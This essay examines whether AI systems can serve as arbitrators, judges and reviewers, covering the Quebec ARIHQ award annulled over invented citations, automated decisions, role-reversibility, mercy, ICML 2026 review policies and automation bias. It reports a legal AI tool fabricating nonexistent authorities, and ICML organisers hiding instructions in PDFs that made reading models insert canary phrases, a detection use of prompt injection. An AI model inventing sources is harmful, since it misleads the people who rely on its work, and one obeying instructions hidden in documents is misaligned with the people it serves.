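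Osman and the association asked the court to annul the award on two grounds. The first was that Jeanniot had got the law wrong. Quebec's civil code gives people three years to sue over a broken contract and forbids them to agree on a different period, so they argued that the 90-day deadline was invalid. Justice Martin Sheehan answered that even if Jeanniot had made an error of law, it would not be a ground for annulment. A court can intervene only if the outcome conflicts with fundamental principles of public policy. The US Supreme Court had taken a similar view of the award in Sutter's case.

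Sheehan also thought the outcome was compatible with Quebec law. Jeanniot was wrong to treat the deadline as a forfeiture clause, because in Quebec only legislation can create a forfeiture. But the province's Court of Appeal had already enforced a 120-day notice requirement in a construction contract. It reasoned that a contractor who gave no notice never acquired a right to sue, so the clause did not shorten the time for suing. Jeanniot's result may therefore have been acceptable despite the mistake.

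The second ground was that Jeanniot had not made the decision himself. His legal analysis relied on a scholarly article, three court judgments and an earlier arbitral award, none of which existed. He had cited no other authorities for his own reasoning. Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result.

The health authority objected that the use of AI is not on the closed list of grounds for annulling an award. Sheehan agreed, but the list includes a failure to follow the arbitration procedure, and he held that people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision by that arbitrator. They choose him for his expertise and experience. The arbitrator must keep his deliberations secret so that the award reflects his opinion and nobody else's. He must also write the reasons himself because, as the Court of Appeal had observed in an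 earlier case, people often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it.

Together, the two rulings come close to the removal test. An award made by an arbitrator with standing binds the parties even if he makes a legal error, but an award he did not really make does not, even if he could properly have reached the same result.

The case does not test standing alone, however, because Jeanniot's invented sources also deprived the parties of a genuine explanation, which is a failure of accountability. Sheehan also did not treat delegation as fatal in itself. He asked how serious the breach was, whether it undermined the integrity of the process and whether it affected the award. He found that the breach probably had an important effect, since a party could reasonably think that checking the sources would have made Jeanniot reconsider. That is possible, but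 Jeanniot might equally have found the Court of Appeal's ruling on notice requirements and come to the same conclusion.

The finding of delegation is also open to question. According to Mayer Brown, Jeanniot told *Global Arbitration Review* that he had written the award himself from his own assessment of the case. He said he had then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, and admitted that he had not checked them. If so, he decided the case himself, and his fault was to give the parties false support for his decision. The invented citations are strong evidence that Jeanniot had not read the cases he cited, but weak evidence of who decided, because they fit his account about as well as they fit Sheehan's.

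### Awards without invented sources

Sheehan said that not every award with false references or AI-assisted drafting should be annulled. His examples were an arbitrator who makes only minimal use of AI and one who uses it on a less important issue. He did not decide what should happen if an AI tool drafts the whole legal analysis from real sources, and the arbitrator then checks the sources and signs the award.

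Wolters Kluwer's commentary on the case, *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, concludes that the award would have survived if Jeanniot had verified his authorities. This goes further than the judgment. Sheehan allowed arbitrators to use researchers, clerks and translators, but held that they must write the decision without delegating it to third parties. An arbitrator who only checked an AI tool's citations might still breach that rule. The parties would then have to show that the breach was serious, which would be difficult if the analysis was sound.

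Sheehan also suggested that a court hearing an ordinary appeal might uphold a correct decision despite a procedural breach. This makes sense, because an appeal court can examine whether the decision was right. A court asked to annul an arbitral award generally can't, so it must pay more attention to who made the award and how. Standing may therefore matter most where nobody is allowed to check whether the decision was right.

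Better AI tools will make such cases harder to detect. Osman's lawyers could challenge Jeanniot's authorship because anyone who looked up his citations could see they were false. If the tool had cited six real judgments and summarised them correctly, Osman would probably never have suspected anything. Its complaint that the wrong decision-maker had decided the case would have been just as valid in principle, but it would have had no evidence. A further problem is whether a human who signs such a document has really reviewed it.

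### The rule against sub-delegation

Sheehan relied partly on an old legal maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, which means that someone who has been given a power may not pass it on without express or implied permission. Without such a rule, the people who confer a power could not control who uses it.

Courts have often been willing to find permission to delegate. In 1943, in *Carltona v. Commissioners of Works*, the owners of an English food factory challenged its wartime requisition because an official had made the decision instead of the responsible minister. The Court of Appeal held that ministers have too much work to attend to everything personally, and treated the official's decision as the minister's own. Parliament would have expected a minister to delegate in this way, but the parties to an arbitration usually expect the arbitrator to decide personally.

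The rule does not necessarily mean that no AI system could ever be an arbitrator or a judge, though guidelines from the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, may seem to suggest this. The guidelines, which Sheehan quotes, forbid judges to delegate their decisions to any judicial assistant, administrative assistant or computer program, however capable.

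But the inference is invalid, because the rule forbids the present office-holder to hand over the decision but does not settle who may hold the office. Suppose Jeanniot had secretly passed the file to another arbitrator on the parties' list of ten. That would clearly have breached the rule, since the parties had not chosen her for this case, yet they could have appointed her at the start. Similarly, a judicial assistant may not decide a judge's cases but may later become a judge.

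Someone who wants to exclude AI from the office needs a separate premise. One example is the French rule, noted by Mayer Brown, that only a natural person may act as an arbitrator, which excludes companies as well as AI systems. In Quebec, Sheehan's objection rested largely on the parties' choice, and Arbitration Matters' *Québec* points out that parties could instead entrust some or all of the decision to AI. Patients can't make that choice for a licensing board, which would need authorisation from someone who can act for the public.

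### A letter that was not a decision

Another argument against AI decision-makers is that, by definition, only a mind can make a decision. The Federal Court of Australia nearly adopted this view in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. He asked the office to cancel the interest and let him settle the debt. *Automated processes*, a note on the case by the law firm Harwood Andrews, explains that a tax officer entered information into a computer-based template. The resulting letter, dated 8 December 2014, offered to accept a lump sum if he paid by 30 January. The tax office later maintained that it had never agreed to cancel the interest.

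Two of the three judges accepted that, on a natural reading, the letter offered to settle both the tax and the interest, but they still ruled against Pintarich. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) reports that they found that no decision to cancel the interest had been made, because no official had gone through a mental process of reaching that conclusion. On this approach, a valid decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion and then express it.

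Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that the test describes what usually happens when someone makes a decision, but doubted that it suits every context. He observed that complex decisions made without any human mental process had once been inconceivable, but that automated systems were changing that. He also thought that a decision should not cease to be one merely because the official had something else in mind. Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* reports that he found the majority's result artificial because it let the tax office disown the part of the letter about interest while treating the payment arrangement in the same letter as binding. In October 2018, Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal.

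The majority's rule sensibly protects against clerical mistakes. If an officer who meant to cancel $3,000 typed $300,000, few people would think the state had decided to give up the larger sum. The rule can also protect citizens, who could object that a computer-generated demand was never a decision. But the rule is worrying when the institution chose the system and sent the letter, and the recipient could not know what anyone there was thinking. An agency could keep the automated letters that suit it and disown the rest. *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article about the case, therefore argues for a flexible, modern reading of the word "decision".

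The mental-process test is also hard to apply to committees. Suppose a board licenses candidates who have both enough knowledge and good character. Its three members vote on each requirement separately:

| Member | Enough knowledge? | Good character? | Should the candidate pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | |

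A three-member licensing board votes separately on each requirement for a licence. A majority finds that the candidate meets each one, so the board grants the licence, although two members think it should not. An institution's decision can therefore come from its rules for combining judgments, and need not match what its members believe. The example does not show that an institution can decide without any minds, because all three members had to think about how to vote.

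Legislators can settle by statute who is entitled to make a decision. Australia's Migration Act allows the immigration minister to arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions. The minister, not the program, has the standing, and the law treats the program's decisions as the minister's own whether or not anyone thought about the individual case.

### Quebec reserves judging for humans

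Four months after the ARIHQ judgment, Quebec's courts adopted common guidelines on AI for their judges. The *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* are dated 31 August and were made public on 4 September 2026. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that the courts had felt some urgency since March, when a newspaper found that a Quebec judgment cited cases that did not exist. The guidelines are recommendations, but they allow no exceptions to their central principle that judging is an exclusively human act. No judge may delegate any part of the decision to an AI system, however sophisticated.

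Judges should not use AI to determine the outcome of a case, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts, decide which facts are relevant or write their reasons. With precautions, they may use it to correct the language of their own texts (but not of draft judgments), to put facts they have already identified in chronological order, or to find information in a specific document. They may also use it to summarise testimony if the summary is strictly descriptive. The courts allow a tool to report what someone said but require a judge to select what matters.

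The Toronto lawyer Dmitry Shniger agrees that judges should do the judging but thinks this distinction is unworkable. He complains in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) that the distinction prevents judges from using AI for what it does well, such as pointing out inconsistencies. He seems right that it is unworkable. A two-page summary of two days of testimony has to leave out nearly everything the witness said, and choosing what to leave out requires some view of what matters. If the tool omits a remark that would have made the judge doubt the witness, it has influenced her assessment of credibility, even if every sentence in the summary is accurate. She could catch the omission by rereading the transcript, but then the summary would have saved her little time.

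The courts defend their principle partly on temporary grounds. They have no approved and secure AI tool of their own, the available ones are opaque, and they promise to revise the guidelines as the technology and their experience develop. But they also hold that AI has neither judgment nor conscience, can't understand the human context of a case and only simulates reasoning. If that is true and stays true, a secure tool would not change who should judge.

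### Whether judging requires a mind

One could reply that the bar on AI judges is only a matter of current law, because people can confer standing on things that have no mind. Neighbours who toss a coin for a strip of land are bound by the result because they agreed to be. In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system whose calls players cannot appeal, though nobody thinks the system understands tennis. On this view, the Quebec courts are describing whom the law now appoints, and a legislature could appoint an AI instead.

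These examples show that a decision can bind people without a mind behind it, but not that a mindless system can judge. A coin toss involves no weighing of arguments, and the system at Wimbledon only measures where a ball landed. Someone who thinks that judging requires a mind can accept both examples and still say that a legislature that appointed an AI judge would have replaced judging with another procedure in the cases the AI decided.

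Aristotle gave the classic argument that a judge needs more than rules. He argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws are general, so they sometimes go wrong in cases the lawmaker did not foresee, and a judge must then decide as the lawmaker would have done. Suppose an exam rule fails anyone who leaves the room, and a candidate leaves to resuscitate someone in the corridor. A good examiner sees at once that the rule was not meant for this case. Philosophers sometimes call this ability moral perception, because it involves noticing what matters in a situation before any rule identifies it.

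In the ARIHQ judgment, Sheehan argued that computer programs lack this flexibility because they follow a programmed logic towards a predetermined result. That describes older software, in which programmers wrote out every rule, but language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including a great deal about exceptions and excuses. A current model would almost certainly excuse the candidate in the corridor. In the simulated war crimes appeal, GPT-4o was unaffected by how sympathetic the defendant was, which is some evidence of rigidity but can't show that AI systems in general can't make exceptions.

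The computer scientist John McCarthy had claimed that we could tell a computer everything judges know. His colleague Joseph Weizenbaum disagreed in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He argued that some human knowledge comes only from living a human life, and that nobody should give computers tasks requiring wisdom as long as nobody knows how to make them wise. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh took the opposite side in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He proposed assessing an AI judge by its written opinions, and accepting it if expert readers find them at least as persuasive as those of human judges. He thought that if the opinions display wisdom and compassion, it doesn't matter how the system produced them.

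Volokh's answer is convincing if understanding matters only as a means to good decisions, since we can then test the decisions. The test would have to be stricter than his, because language models are very good at persuasion and a persuasive opinion may be wrong. It could include unusual cases like the one in the corridor, with experts agreeing on the answers beforehand. If an AI assessor kept passing such tests, we would have little reason to think that its lack of a mind was causing mistakes.

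But people may want a judge to understand them for its own sake. A defendant facing ten years in prison might reasonably want the person who sends him there to understand what that is like, even if a machine would have chosen the same sentence. Proving that the machine is accurate would not answer his complaint. The complaint has much less force when a machine scores a multiple-choice exam, as machines have done for decades without candidates feeling misunderstood. A rejected author is somewhere in between. She wants the referee to understand her argument, but mostly because a referee who misunderstands it is likely to reach the wrong verdict.

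## Reciprocity: being judged by those who can be judged in turn

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue for keeping human judges because of role-reversibility, which means that judges and the people they judge could have been in each other's places. A defendant facing ten years in prison, for example, might want a judge who not only understands the sentence but could one day receive one. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson imagine machine courts in 2049 that decide cases accurately and consistently. They would still object to these courts, because nobody could ever put the machines on trial.

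### The argument from role reversal

In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. In a democracy, the law is a constraint that citizens place on themselves.
2. A judgment under that law is an act of self-rule only if the judge is also vulnerable to such judgments.
3. Machines are not vulnerable to them.
4. A machine's judgment is therefore not an act of self-rule, even if it is correct.

The second premise is the controversial one. Suppose a village votes for a midnight curfew, and two people hand out identical fines for breaking it. One is a villager, who would be fined herself if she stayed out. The other is an officer from a nearby garrison, who is exempt. On this view, they are doing different things even though they apply the same rule to the same facts, because the villager can say that "we" decided on the rule, while the officer is imposing a rule that he does not live under.

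Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. Jurors go back to ordinary life after the verdict, and any of them could be a defendant in a later trial. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this is one of the best reasons for keeping juries, though they don't claim that people invented juries for this reason.

They also concede that gains in accuracy may outweigh the loss of role-reversibility. It would be hard to tell innocent people that they were in prison for the sake of democratic equality when a machine court would have acquitted them. So the argument is a reason to tolerate human courts that are somewhat less accurate than machine ones, but not very bad human courts.

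People say, half-jokingly, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Making robots subject to criminal law would not be enough, because they would also need to have something to lose that is comparable to what a person loses when punished. A person imprisoned for ten years loses ten years of their life, but an AI system switched off for ten years and then restarted may lose nothing.

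### How reversible human judges are

Equality gives us reason to want automated decisions as well as to fear them. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone else has uncontrolled power over them, even if that person is kind. A police officer with wide discretion over whom to search has some of this power. Sparks and Jayaram argue that a publicly controlled automated system would reduce it, because the system has no will of its own and nobody needs to curry favour with it.

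Sparks and Jayaram still feel uneasy about a machine sending someone to prison, and they consider whether this is because a machine can't trade places with the people it judges. Human judges rarely do so either, since many hold office for decades and decide about people much poorer than themselves. If legitimacy required actual role reversal, much human justice would fail too. Sparks and Jayaram argue that the mere possibility of reversal isn't enough, using the example of a society that picks a few children at random to be rulers for life. Anyone might have been a ruler, but hardly anyone would call the result democratic.

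Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that role-reversibility comes in degrees and that lifetime rulers have very little of it. But by that measure, a judge with life tenure seems closer to those rulers than to a juror.

Jamaica has tried something like the removal test. After independence in 1962, it kept the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council as its final court of appeal. The committee is a panel of mostly British judges in London who do not live under Jamaican law. In 1993 it commuted the death sentences of Earl Pratt and Ivan Morgan, who had spent 14 years on death row. The judges' own country had stopped hanging murderers in the 1960s. Jamaica complied with the ruling. Many people in the Caribbean regard the arrangement as a colonial leftover, and Barbados moved its final appeals to a regional court in 2005. Losing reciprocity gave these countries a good reason to change the court,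 but not to ignore its rulings in the meantime.

Sparks and Jayaram suggest that we should be able to blame the people who judge us and expect them to feel it. Someone arguing with a clerk who is only following the rules can complain, but has no one to blame. Sparks and Jayaram are not sure that a democracy needs this, and point out that society isn't like a marriage. Their idea fits human judges better than role reversal does, because it applies even to the judges in London. But it is much closer to accountability than to the thought that the judge might have been the one on trial.

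Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, describes a reciprocity between citizens and judges. Citizens plan their conduct around the law, judges commit themselves to applying the same law, and at a trial each side treats the other as someone who can act on reasons. This does not require them to swap places. He compares it with a passage in Plato, where doctors who treat free citizens discuss the illness and seek consent before prescribing, while those who treat slaves prescribe without explaining anything. Tasioulas thinks an AI judge cannot take part in such a relationship because it cannot commit itself to anything. He leaves open how much this should weigh against better decisions. If he is right, making AI judges liable to punishment would not help, because they would still lack the kind of mind that can make commitments.

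### Other ways to the same ends

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. Role-reversibility could therefore be unnecessary for AI judges even if it is necessary for human ones.

Parents use a similar rule when two children share a cake. One child cuts and the other chooses first, which gives the cutter a reason to cut evenly. The rule is unnecessary if a machine cuts the cake into exact halves.

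This reply works well against the worry that judges who are above the law will abuse their position. A reviewer of the 2019 article on Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend scholarship, holds that the rule of law requires anyone who dispenses justice to be eligible to be subject to it. That is a good principle for kings, who can use their immunity to rob people. A machine has no use for immunity, but the ministry or company that controls it might, so that ministry or company needs to be subject to the law.

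The reply is weaker against the claim about self-rule, because Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think that self-rule partly consists in having a judge who is one of us. But the villagers could vote to hire the officer and so govern themselves through him. They could also vote to install a machine, much as they might vote for speed cameras. If self-rule requires only that the community chose the judge and can dismiss it, standing can provide the self-rule that reciprocity was supposed to provide.

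In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that AI judges are undesirable for a different reason: even when they accurately predict a good judge's decision, their predictions come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts.

### Mercy

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is both central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle.

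Mercy means punishing someone less than they deserve, which makes it different from a sensible exception. The candidate who left the examination room to resuscitate someone did not deserve to fail, so excusing her was only fair. But suppose a man admits to a planned burglary and the judge, moved by his remorse, halves the usual sentence without pretending that he has earned it. A judge who knows that she could have ended up in his position may find this easier.

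Philosophers disagree about whether judges should show mercy. Gray (2024), in *Mercy in Context*, lists Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff among its defenders, but also quotes Jeffrie Murphy, who called mercy "a vice—a product of morally dangerous sentimentality", and Dan Markel, who argued that it undermines "a basic norm of reciprocity and fair dealing". Markel's objection is awkward for Henderson and Brennan-Marquez because it uses reciprocity to argue against mercy. If two men commit the same burglary and only one meets a merciful judge, the other can reasonably complain that he is serving a longer sentence for the same crime.

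It is also doubtful that mercy depends on role reversal. Seneca, whom Henderson and Brennan-Marquez discuss, addressed *On Mercy* to the emperor Nero, whom no Roman court could try, and defined mercy as a superior's leniency towards an inferior. He added that we have all done wrong, which is closer to their view. But that is a reason to remember one's own faults, which an emperor can do without being liable to punishment.

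According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture Brennan-Marquez gave in February, mercy will be "far harder to automate" than consistency because legal rules cannot fully explain it. This is easier to defend than the claim that mercy is impossible to automate, which seems too strong. Nobody can fully explain by rules what makes a joke funny either, but language models often recognise a funny one. A model might learn to recommend leniency in much the same cases as a compassionate judge.

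A shorter sentence may count as mercy only if someone chose to be lenient, but a human could make that choice without judging the case. Many American governors, for example, can commute sentences passed by courts. The argument from mercy therefore supports keeping a human with the power to pardon, but not necessarily a human judge for every case.

This argument is even weaker for most expert gatekeeping. A licensing board that passes an incompetent surgeon out of compassion endangers his patients. A board can show compassion by waiving a late fee or letting a candidate who fell ill retake the exam, but neither requires an examiner who could have been in the candidate's place.

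### What "peer" means

The term "peer review" suggests that science already has something like a jury. "Peer" originally meant an equal in rank. Magna Carta promised free men the judgment of their peers in 1215, and until 1948 British lords accused of serious crimes stood trial before other lords. When Lord de Clifford was tried for manslaughter in 1935 after a fatal car crash, the lords who acquitted him needed no special knowledge of driving.

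Scientific referees are rarely the author's equals in this sense, since a professor may referee a student's first paper. "Peer" can mean a fellow expert, who knows enough to judge the work, or a fellow contributor, who does such work and has a stake in the field. An AI assessor could qualify as an expert, but Bhardwaj thinks a peer must be more than that. He wrote in February 2026 that language models "have not helped build the edifice of knowledge". That claim was harder to maintain by October, when OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture. The proof did not affect his other objection, that the models have no stake in whether a finding is true.

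Bhardwaj concludes that only a peer can say whether a work belongs in a field's shared conversation. This is plausible for judgments of importance and fit, because the people in a field partly set those standards themselves, but much less plausible for judgments of error. If a medical journal's statistician, who has never submitted a paper and never will, finds that the authors divided by the wrong number, they can't dismiss her objection on the grounds that she isn't a peer.

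Even among human referees, reciprocity is less complete than the word "peer" implies. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had 76,159 authors and fewer than 20,000 reviewers and area chairs of all ranks. At least 73 per cent of the authors therefore judged nobody's work there that year, though most of them could presumably do so later in their careers.

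Examiners and licensing boards are less reciprocal than juries. A bar candidate has no power over her examiners, and a medical student may not know enough to assess theirs. The examiners once sat an examination themselves, and a successful candidate may set one in thirty years. But this doesn't help the candidates who fail, because they never become examiners.

The fact that a board's members practise the profession they regulate can also be a reason to distrust it. North Carolina's dental board, six of whose eight members were practising dentists, sent dozens of letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that a board controlled by practitioners is immune from competition law only if the state actively supervises it. Many licensing boards include lay members, who will never sit the examination, partly to protect the public from such self-interest.

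Patients might also care that an examiner, unlike an AI assessor, may one day need a surgeon herself. But this probably does little to make her careful, because the candidate she is examining is very unlikely to be the one who operates on her.

### Reviewing as an exchange

Authors also owe some hours of refereeing in return for the unpaid hours that others spend on their papers. This form of reciprocity has little to do with equality. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the conference's programme chairs wrote that they expect authors to "give back to the community for the service that they receive".

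ICML turned this expectation into rules. Each paper had to nominate a qualified reciprocal reviewer, and anyone who submitted four or more papers had to review or help run the conference, with some exemptions. Reviewers who failed in their duties risked having all their own papers rejected.

The conference applied the same idea to AI. Its strict policy banned any use of language models in reviewing, while its permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their prose, but not to judge the work. Authors could insist on the strict policy, but under what ICML called the reciprocity requirement, any who also reviewed had to be willing to follow it themselves.

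Kim and colleagues report that authors required the strict policy for 29.4 per cent of main-track papers, but only 16.2 per cent of reviewers preferred to work under it. Another 49.9 per cent of reviewers would accept either policy, so there were enough reviewers for those papers. The gap still suggests that unaided reviewing appeals more to authors than to reviewers.

To catch violations, the organisers hid an instruction in each PDF that told any language model reading it to include two specific phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report that the hidden instructions exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. A human checked every case. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal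 reviewers for papers still under consideration, and the conference rejected all 497 of those papers. The other 108 had no such paper, so this penalty could not apply to them.

The organisers punished people for breaking an agreement, not for inaccuracy, and explicitly made no judgment about the quality of the reviews. They defended the punishment as a way to protect trust. The conference's randomised experiment found that the choice of policy made almost no difference to decisions.

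Rejecting the papers seems fair to the reviewers, but it is an odd way to select research. ICML accepted 26.6 per cent of submissions, so if the 497 papers were typical, it would otherwise have accepted about 130 of them. The reviewers' co-authors may have done nothing wrong, and readers could learn nothing about the research from the rejections. The penalty also works only on people who want something from the conference, and an AI assessor wants nothing from it.

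### When comments cost nothing

Li complains about a different imbalance in having to answer every comment in an AI review. He wants editors to spare authors from rebutting "low-effort AI output".

Suppose a referee spends five hours writing eight comments, and each takes the authors two hours to answer. She has caused about three hours of work for every hour of her own. If another referee generates 30 such comments in ten minutes, he causes 60 hours of work, or 360 hours for every hour he spent. A referee who has to write out each comment is also less likely to bother with trivial ones.

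But the effort behind a comment has no bearing on whether it is right. If an AI finds a counterexample to the main theorem in ten seconds, the authors still owe their readers a correction. Editors could deal with much of the imbalance by deleting trivial comments or limiting how many each referee may send. Li worries less about AI reviews that authors are free to ignore. He also wants editors to be able to discard a review they strongly suspect an AI wrote, which would save authors a lot of work but could lose a correct objection.

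Whether AI removes the duty to review or breaks the exchange depends largely on what people have agreed. If flatmates take turns washing up and one buys a dishwasher for everyone, nobody can complain that he no longer scrubs plates. But if they have agreed to wash the good pans by hand, and he secretly puts them in the machine while the others keep scrubbing, he is taking advantage of them.

A journal that openly runs an AI check on every paper takes on some of the reviewing work itself. It can reasonably ask less of its referees, since they no longer have to hunt for every error. A referee who secretly pastes in a model's report takes advantage of colleagues who read his papers themselves. He also adds little, because the journal could have run the model without him.

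Authors could even out the workload by having an AI write their replies, but the editor would then be reading a correspondence between two models, with no way to tell whether any author or referee had thought about the paper.

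## When a human signs an AI's judgment

Most institutions that use AI assessors avoid the question of whether an AI system could be a referee, examiner or judge. They use sign-off, in which the system proposes a judgment and a human formally adopts it. Under ICLR's rules for its 2026 conference, for example, reviewers who use a language model must disclose this and are responsible for its output.

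On this view, a human referee can add to an AI system's accuracy the standing and accountability that the system lacks. An editor invited her and can question her, so a report that she adopts should carry both her standing and her accountability, even if an AI wrote most of it.

Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* argues that a referee commits fraud if she secretly submits an AI's work under her own name, just as she would if she submitted a colleague's, because the editor asked her in particular for the report. A reader replied that using AI to check a paper is more like using a calculator than handing the job to a colleague, because the referee still applies her own judgment. Some referees do and others don't, and an editor can't tell which from their signatures.

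### What a signature needs

Suppose an examination board gives an examiner an AI system's marks for 60 essays and an hour to approve them. Her signature adds something only if she understands the marks. To do that, she has to know the board's standard and see how each essay meets it or falls short, which takes more than a minute per essay.

She must also be able to reject a mark. If approving one takes a click and changing one takes a written justification to her supervisor, she will probably change very few. And if a candidate appeals, she has to be able to defend the mark without asking the system what to say.

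A board's rules could make her approved marks count even if she met none of these conditions. But her accountability would carry over to those marks only partly, because the board could punish her for a bad mark but she could not explain it. Even standing does not always carry over. In the ARIHQ case, a court annulled an award signed by a properly chosen arbitrator because it found that he had left the reasoning to an AI tool.

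### The ICML experiment

The best evidence on how reviewers behave under such rules comes from ICML 2026, which had a strict policy that banned language models and a permissive one that allowed limited help from them. Both policies held reviewers fully responsible for their reviews. Even under the permissive policy, reviewers could not ask a model about a paper's strengths and weaknesses or for points to raise.

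Kim and colleagues, several of whom helped run the conference, turned this arrangement into a randomised experiment. There were 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, and the team moved a random tenth of them to the strict policy and left the rest under the permissive one.

| Outcome | Strict policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
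| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The differences in decisions, average scores and average confidence could easily be due to chance. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 per cent longer, and the area chairs who supervised the reviewers rated those reviews 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. About half of that advantage disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length.

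They also randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers, all willing to work under either policy, to one of the two policies and compared the groups' reviews of the same 940 papers. The average scores differed by 0.002 points.

In July, 1,486 reviewers and area chairs completed an anonymous survey. Of the reviewers under the strict policy, 22.5 per cent admitted using a language model anyway. Of those under the permissive policy, 36.5 per cent admitted at least one forbidden use, such as brainstorming feedback (24.2 per cent) or drafting part of the review (16.2 per cent). Many blamed their workload or said they had been unsure what was allowed. The true rates may well be higher, since the survey excluded people the conference had already caught, and some respondents may not have admitted breaking the rules.

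The philosopher Brian Weatherson, commenting on the Daily Nous article, compares rules on AI to speed limits. Some people can drive fast safely, but a rule that only told everyone to be safe would lead too many to speed. Similarly, AI might improve some reviews, but allowing it could still make the average review worse, because people would slip from using it as a double check to letting it write the report. The survey gives him some support, since over a third of the reviewers with limited permission went beyond it. But the area chairs did not think the average review got worse.

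### Whose judgment is in the review

The experiment compared two policies, and many reviewers ignored theirs, so the nearly identical scores can't show that AI has no influence on reviewers' judgments. A text detector classified 48 per cent of sampled reviews by people randomly assigned to the strict policy as human-written, compared with 35 per cent under the permissive policy.

If AI affects a reviewer's score only when it also helps to write the review, the policy could have changed the scores of only about 13 reviews in 100. The margin of error on the average score was about 0.07 points, so AI could have moved the scores in those 13 reviews by about half a point (0.07 divided by 0.13) without the experiment detecting it. If AI also influences reviewers who write their own text, the effect would have to be much smaller to go undetected, because 92 per cent of surveyed reviewers under the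 permissive policy said they had used AI for something.

Equal acceptance rates can also hide changes in which papers get in. If AI led reviewers to accept 100 papers they would have rejected, and reject 100 they would have accepted, the rate would stay the same.

Readers also can't tell from a score how the reviewer arrived at it. One reviewer may give a paper a 4 after reading it closely, and another because a model suggested it. The survey is more informative, because Kim and colleagues asked reviewers who had used AI whether they would stand behind all the substantive claims in their reviews. Of these reviewers, 83 per cent said they would. The other 17 per cent had signed reviews containing claims they would hesitate to stand behind. Kim and colleagues did not ask this of reviewers who had worked without AI, some of whom may also have had doubts about their reviews.

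### Trusting the machine

One reviewer in the survey admitted that a model may sometimes have changed their final judgment. Automation bias is people's tendency to defer to automated systems and check less for themselves. It can lead a referee to make an error of omission, such as skipping a flawed proof because the AI review found no fault in it, or an error of commission, such as repeating the AI's complaint that a study has no control group when the paper describes one.

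*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews evidence that experts also rely too heavily on algorithms. London police officers checking matches from a facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate.

People also overrule machines when they shouldn't. Green reports that judges in several parts of the United States often detained defendants before trial when a risk assessment had recommended release. The judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

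A human who is free to reject a machine's judgments can therefore make the results worse. Suppose an AI assessor misjudges 20 of 1,000 candidates. An examiner reviews its decisions and corrects half of the mistakes, but she also wrongly reverses 2 per cent of the 980 correct decisions, which is about 20. There are now about 30 mistakes instead of 20. Only one file in 50 contains an AI mistake, so it is also hard for her to stay alert.

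Most of this research predates current language models and concerns systems that produced a score or an alert. An AI assessor that writes out its reasons gives the human more to check, but those reasons can also make a wrong judgment more persuasive.

### Blaming the person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) describes how the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, even if they barely controlled it. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A person who signs an AI's judgment can end up in this position.

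One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The car's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the automatic braking that would probably have stopped the car in time. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

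An examiner who approves 60 essays an hour is in a similar position. If the marks were badly wrong, the board could truthfully say she had signed every one, although the board had set the pace. The arbitrator in the ARIHQ case fits the idea less well, since he could easily have looked up the five sources he cited.

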